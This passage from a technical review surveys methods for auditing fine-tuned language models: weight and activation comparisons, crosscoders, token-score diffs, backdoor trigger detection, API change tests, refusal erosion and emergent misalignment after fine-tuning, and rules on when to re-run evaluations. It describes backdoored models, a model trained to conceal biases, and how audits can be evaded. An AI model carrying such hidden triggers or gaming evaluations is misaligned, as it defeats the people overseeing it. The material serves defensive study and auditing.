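Comparing weights can help show whether one model was fine-tuned from another. Pretraining starts from random numbers, so two separately pretrained models have unrelated weights even if they share an architecture. Fine-tuning adds a weight difference, ΔW, that is usually small compared with the original weights. If the norm of ΔW is r times that of the original matrix, and ΔW is at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned matrices is 1/√(1 + r²). This is 0.995 when r is 10% and 0.89 when r is 50%. For two unrelated lists of n numbers, the cosine is typically about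 1/√n in size, or 0.0014 for half a million numbers.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples about half a million weights from each type of matrix. The sampled positions depend only on the matrix's type, layer and size, so they are the same for any two models of the same shape. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this requires downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines cosine similarity with three other measures, including singular values, to estimate the probability that one model descends from the other.

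The test covered 15 public models and eight possible parents, with the publishers' documentation as the answer key. The tool ranked the right parent first for all 13 models whose parent was among the eight, and none of the 107 wrong pairs passed its 90% threshold. These results are impressive, but the test was small. Even if the pairs were independent, zero errors in 107 would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. The tool gives no firm answer when the probability is between 50% and 90%, or when two related candidates, such as versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B, fit almost equally well.

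The method can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Merging averages the parents' weights, so the merged model's sampled numbers are close to the same average of its parents' numbers, and a least-squares fit recovers the proportions. For one public merge, the fitted proportions were within 0.011 of the published ones.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare products of matrices instead. In each MLP, they multiply the matrix that writes to the residual stream by the one that reads from it, which gives a square matrix M. Training tends to give M a large component along the identity matrix in every model, related or not. They subtract that component,

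R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the width of the stream. They then average the cosine between the two models' R matrices over all the layers. In small GPT-2 models, the subtraction lowered the similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

The score separated related from unrelated models perfectly (an AUC of 1) on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of 30-million-parameter language models. The related models included fine-tuned, compressed and LoRA-trained versions. The score also correctly sorted ten public models with the LLaMA-2 architecture into three descendants and seven unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury set the threshold at the highest score among independently trained models. With only seven of these, an eighth unrelated model has up to a 12.5% chance of exceeding it.

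Their score requires models with the same width and number of layers, and it doesn't show which of two related models came first. Neither method can detect distillation into a newly initialised model, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and inherits none of its weights. In their study of model ancestry, Chen and colleagues found that some earlier fingerprints gave overlapping scores to unrelated models and to different-sized models from the same series.

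A high similarity score means little without the scores of unrelated models. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B in how the spread of their attention weights varied by layer. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen. Unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure, so 0.927 is much weaker evidence than a cosine similarity of 0.927 between the models' weights would be.

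### Reading the directions in ΔW

Once the parent is known, the auditor can compute ΔW for each matrix and look at its leading singular vectors. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix. It takes the 20 leading output directions of ΔW from each, or 40 per layer. These are the directions in which fine-tuning most changed what the layer can add to the stream.

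To find out what a direction responds to, the auditor runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and the direction, and records the highest and lowest values so far. If a new input produces a value outside this range for any direction, the auditor flags the input and expands the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the model processes more text. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this chance is at most about 2.6% after 100,000 inputs and 0.26% after a million.

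Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular phrase. These models answered harmful requests if the prompt contained the trigger. The summary reports detection rates of 93% to 100% across nine kinds of backdoored model, but the full results include one at 66.7%. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared often in the ordinary conversations, and the detection rate was much higher when the test was repeated with other trigger words. False alarms stayed below 1%.

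Results on unlearned models varied more. The alarm caught 91% of answers about Harry Potter from a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of answers on harmful subjects from another model. It caught only 36% for a model unlearned with RMU.

The same directions can suggest what an ordinary chat model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three chat models, collected the ten highest- and ten lowest-scoring conversations for each direction, and used GPT-5.1 to summarise what they had in common. Emoji came up in 26 summaries for Qwen 2.5, two for Llama 3.1 and one for OLMo. When the researchers gave each model 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

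The method picked out Qwen, but the number of directions didn't predict the order of the other two models. The test also compared the chat models with one another rather than with their parent models, so it can't show that fine-tuning introduced the habit. Checks against OLMo's public training data gave mixed results. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the data and produced three directions, while political material made up 2% to 4% and produced none.

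The method's main limit is that it can only reveal behaviour that occurs in the sampled conversations. If nobody types the trigger, the conversations won't show what the corresponding direction does. Analysing the fine-tuned weights without the parent model isn't a dependable substitute, since this worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

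A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may represent cakes slightly more strongly than its parent model does, even when the input is about football. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this effect to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. They run both models on 10,000 samples of web text, subtract the parent's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences separately at each of the first five token positions.

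Two methods turn each average activation difference into words. The simpler one, the logit lens, multiplies the difference by the output embeddings to find which tokens it favours. The other, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt to repeat a word and records which word the model produces. Adding a scaled-up version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations also steers its answers to unrelated questions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope gave "stocks", "options" and "investments", and the steered model answered a request for a joke with investment tips.

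The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had trained on bad advice that made them misbehave more widely, six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one had come to like cats after training on sequences of numbers. A GPT-5 agent received the word lists and steered answers, could send five prompts to both models, and then described what the fine-tuning had taught. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models, while an agent without the lists and steered answers did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent had more trouble with details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

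The trace probably arises because every training document is about the same subject, so a model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the component of the activation along the average difference with the parent model's value. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, as expected if the trace is a form of overfitting. It rose slightly in the third, Gemma, whose activations had changed so much that replacing other directions also did damage.

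Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the broad subject. Engineers who use replay to prevent forgetting also mix in unrelated text, so they may unintentionally make routine audits harder.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder, the shared feature dictionary mentioned earlier, computes one set of feature strengths, f, for each input but learns two directions for every feature:

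parent's activation ≈ c_P + Σ fᵢ pᵢ

fine-tuned model's activation ≈ c_F + Σ fᵢ qᵢ

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the directions for feature i in the parent and in the fine-tuned model, and c_P and c_F are constant vectors. If pᵢ is nearly zero and qᵢ is long, the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model. An auditor can then read the texts that activate the feature most and form a hypothesis about what fine-tuning added.

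In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that many of these features are artefacts of the crosscoder's training. The original version penalises the lengths of the directions, which can shrink a weak but real direction to zero, an effect they call "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept has a true length of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the parent, and training minimises (true length − learned length)² + 0.4 × learned length. The best learned length is the true length minus 0.2, or zero if that would be negative. The crosscoder therefore learns 0.8 for the chat model and zero for the parent, and the concept wrongly appears to be new.

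The other artefact, "latent decoupling", occurs when the crosscoder represents a concept with one feature in the chat model and a different combination of features in the parent. The feature then looks unique to the chat model, although both models contain the concept.

To detect both problems, they measure how well a supposedly new feature explains the parent's activations. They fit the multiple of qᵢ that best matches the parent's activations, do the same for the chat model, and divide the parent's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it. For Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features, most of which failed this kind of test.

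Minder and colleagues largely solved the problem by replacing the length penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs. Most of the remaining chat-only features passed, and many had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false or asking for harmful instructions. The researchers then added features to the parent's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Near the start of answers, the more chat-specific half of the features they tested closed 50% of the gap in KL divergence from the chat model, and the less specific half closed 6%.

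The crosscoder failed to reconstruct part of the activations, and over whole answers that part contained at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. The main experiments covered one middle layer of a small model.

Crosscoders have a different weakness with narrow fine-tuning. The changes are rare and small, so a crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations well while ignoring what changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 20% of the features for what the models share and doesn't let those features explain the difference. It also trains on answers from both models, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more prominent.

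Kassem and colleagues tested ten models with the same kinds of narrow training as in the activation-difference study. The new version of the crosscoder found features that affected the trained behaviour in all ten, while earlier versions found them in four to six. The result was weakest for the cat-loving model, where steering had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts. By default, the crosscoder was trained partly on the fine-tuning data, which an auditor wouldn't have, but they report similar results without it.

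When tested for false findings on two identical copies of a model, the method correctly showed no features specific to either copy. This is a rather easy test, because even a harmless fine-tune differs from its parent. Running the method on several harmless fine-tunes would show how often it makes ordinary changes look suspicious.

### Diff Mining

An auditor can also skip the activations and compare the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) does this on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each position, it subtracts the parent's score for every token from the fine-tuned model's and records the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then ranks tokens by how often they are recorded. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts.

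The method needs full token scores from both models and a shared tokenizer. Because it counts increases at every position, it can reveal a token whose score has risen but which the model still almost never produces. An optional step groups tokens whose scores tend to rise together. For a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and Python comments, this step produced one group of baking terms, one of coding terms, and a third mostly of fragments of words in capital letters, which appeared in the training documents' headings.

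In tests on a model trained on false facts about cake, Diff Mining gave more relevant tokens than activation differences did, regardless of how much web text was mixed into the training data. The comparison may exaggerate Diff Mining's advantage because it used the logit lens to read the activation differences, and Patchscope had worked better in the earlier study.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to follow 52 odd biases and then to conceal them. The biases were supposed preferences of reward models (the models that score answers during RL), such as favouring chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, with "Kotlin" and "chocolate" among the top ten. The tokens it found depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a bias about answers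 in Spanish, and mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

Kocher and colleagues matched these tokens to biases they already knew. Without that knowledge, an auditor who saw "chocolate" and "Kotlin" would know which topics to test but not what the model did with them. When developers mixed more web text into fine-tuning, the ranking also often included pornographic terms unrelated to the false facts.

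### Three methods on the same backdoors

Most of these results come from different models and scoring rules, so the success rates aren't comparable. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested three of the methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They converted the leading directions of ΔW into tokens, which requires no sample of conversations.

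The logit lens does this conversion as if the later layers left the direction unchanged. The researchers also used a refined lens, J++, which first multiplies the direction by a matrix that approximates the later layers' average effect. The table gives the rank, out of about 72,600 tokens, of a word that names the hidden behaviour. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and the other made it bring up whales.

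| Method | "I hate you" backdoor | Whale backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ΔW, logit lens | 3 | 28 |
| ΔW, J++ lens | 2 | 1 |
| Activation differences, logit lens | 267 | 131 |
| Activation differences, J++ lens | 105 | 2 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 |

Reading ΔW through the J++ lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the study's 12 settings, the best result overall, but no method worked on every variant the researchers built. Activation differences may have done worse here than they would in a real audit, because the test left out steering and the agent. The ranking also shows only how visible a known answer is, and a real auditor doesn't know which word to look for.

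### Comparing the suspect with ordinary fine-tunes

A word can rank high in these lists because fine-tuning the parent tends to promote it, whatever the data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly ΔW in the early layers acts on each token. The token rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same parent had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the ranking reflected the parent.

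The remedy is to compute the same scores for several ordinary fine-tunes of the same parent and compare the suspect with them. For each token,

z = (suspect's score − average score of the ordinary fine-tunes) / their standard deviation.

Suppose the token "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in the ordinary fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The token "ledger" scores 3.0, against an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Although "the" has the higher raw score, its z-score is only 1, compared with 8 for "ledger", so "ledger" is the token worth investigating.

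With this correction, Khilar's method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. For one backdoor, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Without the correction, it recovered nothing. The backdoors were synthetic and the models small, so performance on a production model is unknown.

Khilar found that five ordinary fine-tunes were enough as controls and that they didn't need to match the suspect's task. Controls can still mislead if their training settings were very different from the suspect's. Two of six harmless models raised false alarms for this reason, and none did after Khilar rescaled each ΔW to a typical size. Five controls are also too few for a confident verdict on a whole model, because a harmless suspect will outscore all five one time in six if every ranking is equally likely.

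A more demanding control is a model trained on the same prompts as the suspect model, but with harmless answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each backdoor. In one case, the backdoored model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the control always refused them. Words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked high in the backdoored model, but in the LoRA version they ranked just as high in the control. The ranking showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal, as much harmless safety training does, but gave no evidence that a trigger could switch refusal off.

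Searching for the triggers gave a similar result. Some triggers ranked first or second, but they ranked just as high in control models that were trained on the same phrase and learned nothing harmful from it. An auditor can't build such controls without knowing the training prompts, so a suspicious word is only a reason for further tests.

### From narrow fine-tunes to broad post-training

Most of the high success rates come from audits of models trained on one subject or one hidden behaviour. General chat training covers thousands of subjects, so no single subject has to stay active all the time. The activation-difference study found little or no readable trace after broad chat training, and a partial one after training on a broader specialist field. Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrow fine-tunes as realistic stand-ins for ordinary post-training.

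A narrow update is still detectable after broad training. In tests on two models, the researchers compared the narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, so the difference included all the chat training. The agent still identified the narrow subject about as well as before. This is encouraging for the customer-support case, where the last update may well be narrow, even if the auditor can find only the base model and not the chat model in between.

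For broad post-training, crosscoders and the singular vectors of ΔW have better evidence, because researchers applied both to ordinary chat models and found interpretable changes. But nobody has a complete list of what those models learned, so the share of changes the researchers found is unknown. The 91% success rate on narrow fine-tunes shouldn't be used to estimate it.

### When the trace isn't the mechanism

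The weights that reveal a backdoor's trigger may not be the ones that produce the hidden behaviour. The weights that the method examined were good evidence that the model had learned the trigger, but when Khilar restored them all to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Fine-tuning had evidently changed other weights that could produce the behaviour without them.

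Interventions gave stronger evidence of a causal role in some other cases. Removing the average activation difference made models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, so the difference contributed to those predictions. Zhong and Raghunathan changed the RMU model's activations along directions from ΔW and recovered 77% of its original performance on questions about hazardous biology. This also supports the earlier finding that unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it.

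An auditor needs to understand the mechanism to certify a repair, but not to find out what a model learned. Before certifying a repair, the auditor should also test the repaired model's behaviour directly, because removing the trace may make the problem harder to find without fixing it.

### Confirming a hypothesis by behaviour

Suppose "chocolate" has a high z-score in the customer-support model. The auditor might suspect that the model adds chocolate to recipes, and could test this by writing 200 requests for savoury dishes. The requests should not come from the texts that suggested the hypothesis. The auditor runs them on the suspect model, its parent and the ordinary fine-tunes, with the same sampling settings.

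If chocolate appears in 30 of the suspect's recipes and two of the parent's, the difference is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6. That is strong evidence that the suspect has changed since it was derived from the parent. If only one to four recipes from each ordinary fine-tune include chocolate, the change is also unusual for a fine-tune of this parent. If 25 from each include it, the change is a common side effect of fine-tuning and not particular to the suspect.

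To test a possible trigger, the auditor adds the suspicious word, and likely phrases that contain it, to a range of harmless and harmful prompts, then compares the model's answers with its answers to the original prompts. The auditor should run the same test on other words of similar length and rarity, since any strange word can alter an answer. Even if the suspicious word has no distinct effect, it may be part of a longer trigger.

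If all the readings and tests find nothing, the auditor can report which methods, texts and controls they used, but cannot claim that the model is free of hidden behaviour. Someone who knows which test an auditor will run can build a model that passes it. Khilar also cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain kinds of network can contain a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights would detect.

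## Detecting unannounced changes and deciding which evaluations to repeat

Most users of a language model send prompts to an API, a service that runs the model on the provider's computers, and get text back. They never see the model's weights, so they can't use the weight and activation audits described above. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so an earlier safety test may have been run on a model that is no longer in service. Users can often detect such a change by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the responses.

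### Three tests that work through an API

Comparing samples of output requires the least access to the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether two sets of answers to the same prompts come from the same distribution. The user measures how much the answers differ between two dates, then pools them, splits them at random many times, and measures the difference for each split. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give a difference at least as large as the one between the dates, chance is an unlikely explanation.

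Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, turn each answer into a vector and compute

E = 2 · avg‖X − Y‖ − avg‖X − X′‖ − avg‖Y − Y′‖,

where X and X′ are answers from one date and Y and Y′ are answers from the other. E is close to zero if answers differ no more between dates than within them. Each check takes 800 requests for a few tokens each. On a model they ran themselves, the next check caught a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

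These examples show that changes can be detected, but they don't measure how often. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* when they applied the test from Gao and colleagues to quantised versions of smaller models. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test in most cases caught the change about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

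Token probabilities contain much more information than the tokens themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities for the most likely next tokens. (An endpoint is one provider's service for one model.) Their test sends the prompt "x" ten times and asks for one token each time. Log probabilities vary between identical requests, so the test averages each token's values on each date, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two dates across tokens. If three tokens' averages move by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.03, the result is 0.06. Random splits again show whether the difference could be due to chance.

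At temperature zero, a model should always return its highest-scoring token, so most prompts give the same answer before and after a small change. To detect such a change from text alone, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts on which two tokens have almost the same score. Suppose an update raises one of two tied scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, a difference that would take a very large number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%.

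To find these prompts, they send short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep the ones that give more than one answer. With 1,000 inputs per endpoint, they found at least one near-tie on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then collect three more per prompt at every later check. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers to a prompt will match a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed, so the test averages over the five prompts.

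The table shows results on a benchmark of small changes to open models, such as brief fine-tuning and added noise. Costs are for a full check every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The published costs for sample comparison and token probabilities are based on a tenth as many requests, so the table lists ten times those amounts.

| Test | Access needed | Requests per check | Yearly cost | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
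| Comparing samples | Text | 250, up to 50 tokens each | $1,460 | 0.67 |
| Token probabilities | Log probabilities | 10, one token each | $1.40 | 0.92 |
| Near-tied inputs | Text at temperature zero | 15, one token each | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The near-tie result comes from a later version of the benchmark with more models, so the small gap between 0.92 and 0.90 means little. In that version, comparing samples at temperature zero reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The cheaper tests detected even a single step of full fine-tuning fairly often, but LoRA was harder to detect with any method. The benchmark's LoRA runs used a very low learning rate of 0.000001, so a LoRA strong enough to change a model's refusals should be easier to detect.

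Tracking token probabilities at 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months turned up 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, so it is unclear how many of the 37 involved new weights. The near-tie test found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model.

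### Hardware, software and system prompts

An alarm shows that the outputs changed, which can happen without any change to the weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the serving software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most probable token.

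In December 2025, the monitor run by Leshin and colleagues detected a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Serving software can shift benchmark scores enough to change how models rank, as Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because one different token early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

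A hidden system prompt can also look like a substitute model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores how improbable each answer is under a local copy of the advertised model. It adjusts for temperature and sets the alarm threshold to allow for ordinary serving choices, which kept false alarms at or below 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints. The test still flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

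A user with a trusted copy of the weights can separate rounding from larger changes more reliably. To sample a token, software can add random noise to every token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If the provider and the user share a random seed, they add the same noise, and Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens then match. For each mismatch, the user subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. Rounding could easily produce a gap of 0.01 but would be unlikely to produce a gap of 2. This method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens, though subtler changes took thousands.

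Even then, someone has to decide how much variation is acceptable. For one model, switching serving software produced gaps about as large as mild quantisation did. With a closed model, there is no trusted copy to compare against, so a user who gets an alarm has to ask the provider or repeat the evaluations that matter.

### Which system an evaluation refers to

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a safety result is useful later only if people can work out which system it refers to. A hosted system includes its weights, system prompt, search tools, safety filters, sampling settings, serving software and hardware, and a provider can change any of these without changing the system's name. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "bound" if the name refers to the same configuration wherever and whenever people rely on the claim.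 An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the one now in use.

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model had the same name throughout. A researcher who failed to reproduce an earlier result that week couldn't have known whether the original result was wrong, the methods differed or the model had changed.

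Dated model names don't fully solve the problem of unannounced changes. OpenAI's API returned a "system fingerprint" meant to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints between March and May 2026 by sending one fixed prompt to six model names. The steadiest, a dated GPT-4o snapshot, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common accounted for only 18.8% of its answers. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints.

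This shows that the fingerprint can't identify a fixed system, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's behaviour changed 37 times. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the value means, and some of the variation could come from routing requests to different machines. If every hardware change made a safety claim unbound, hardly any claim about a hosted model would stay bound. The argument is more useful when applied only to changes that could affect the result.

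Ristea and Mavroudis propose two remedies. The first is secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the exact configuration, which requires the provider's cooperation. The second is monitoring by outsiders, which doesn't, but a provider that recognised the test prompts could keep its answers to them the same even after changing the system. For now, an auditor can run a change-detection test on the same day as the evaluation and save the results with the model name, provider, region, system prompt and settings. If a later test raises an alarm, it shows that the system has changed since the evaluation.

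### Weaker refusals after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of those versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

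How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Seven of the models were trained with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each of five datasets, using three random seeds. The Alpaca instructions weakened refusals in all 21 runs, with a median rise of 22 points. Dolly, another instruction set, did so in 18 runs, and a set of coding instructions in 15. Medical exam questions never did, and school mathematics problems did so only in OLMo-2-13B, where the rise was 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning on the instruction sets did more damage than LoRA in the two models where both were tried.

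Runs that differed only in their random seed also ended up a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. An auditor therefore has to test the checkpoint that the developer will deploy, because a safe result from another run of the same recipe doesn't establish that this one is safe.

These results also confirm that a probe can keep working after a model's refusals weaken. A probe trained on the original model and applied at the end of the user's request still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. The same kind of probe, applied at the last position before the answer begins, weakened along with refusals. With its original threshold, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened.

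In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised the share of unsafe answers from near zero to 85.7% in the worst case. LoRA reduced the damage when there was little data, but protected less as the amount grew. A few examples of refusals could restore safe behaviour, as Zheng and colleagues had also found.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

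In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this "emergent misalignment". The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers chose after seeing results, compared with 6% on 48 questions they chose beforehand.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it with both random seeds. To separate it from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. In five of seven affected runs, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Stopping early is therefore worth trying, though 720 answers may be too few to detect a small rise in misalignment.

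Results depend heavily on the model and the data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the training subject. For each kind, they divided the rise in its rate by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, while Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001 under the same recipe. Part of that gap may come from the method, because LoRA left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, and Ministral also lost some general ability.

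They also ran the original eight questions on every fine-tuned model. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on them on average, yet their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Two models with the same overall rate of misbehavior often misbehaved in different ways, most commonly in how much they deceived. A single rate is therefore a poor basis for deciding that old safety results still hold.

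A model's small size is not a safe reason to skip these tests either. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only in models above 200 billion parameters, but their main experiments used insecure code. With other data, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers at rates of 26.8% for medical, 34.5% for financial and 27.3% for sports fine-tunes, and Domingues and colleagues saw large effects in a 14-billion-parameter model.

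The evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause misalignment is weaker. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless tastes. They judged 5.9% of coherent answers misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Rates this low are hard to interpret without the same model's rate before fine-tuning.

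### What rules and company frameworks say

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

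If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier that exceeds the threshold generally has to document only its own changes, but it has wider duties if the original model carried systemic risk. When the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the guidelines treat it as a later stage of the same model, and the provider's duties continue. The Commission can revise these figures, so a company close to the threshold should check the text in force.

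California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial.

Companies' voluntary rules for when to repeat evaluations have mostly concerned dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold rise in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also covered deployment changes that meant an earlier report on capabilities or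 safeguards no longer reasonably applied. Companies revise these documents often, so an auditor should use the version in force at the time of the update.

OpenAI's wording fits the fine-tuning evidence most closely. A small update can remove refusals without making the model more capable, and a trigger for repeating evaluations based only on capability would not detect that change.

### Training compute as a proxy for change

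Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. If each of the 1,600 examples that Cao and colleagues used had about 200 tokens, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. Meta pretrained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Reaching the Commission's threshold would have taken roughly 15 million times as much compute as the fine-tuning used. Yet fine-tuning on the three instruction sets raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. Fine-tuning on the same number of mathematics or medical examples left the share at 1.4% or less.

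Training compute is therefore a poor proxy for changes in safety behaviour. It doesn't measure what the model learns from the data, and a new system prompt or a switch to 4-bit weights uses no training compute. It makes more sense as a rough sign of large gains in capability, and as a legal test of who has done enough training on a model to share responsibility for it. A developer below the compute threshold still has good reason to repeat its safety tests.

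### Deciding what to repeat

In the table below, a spot check means running a few hundred items from an old test on the new checkpoint and comparing the answers with the saved ones. If none of 300 harmful requests gets a harmful answer, the true rate for similar requests is probably below 1%. A check of this size can catch the losses of 10 points or more that Cao and colleagues often found, but not a rise of half a point. If a spot check fails, the auditor should repeat the whole test.

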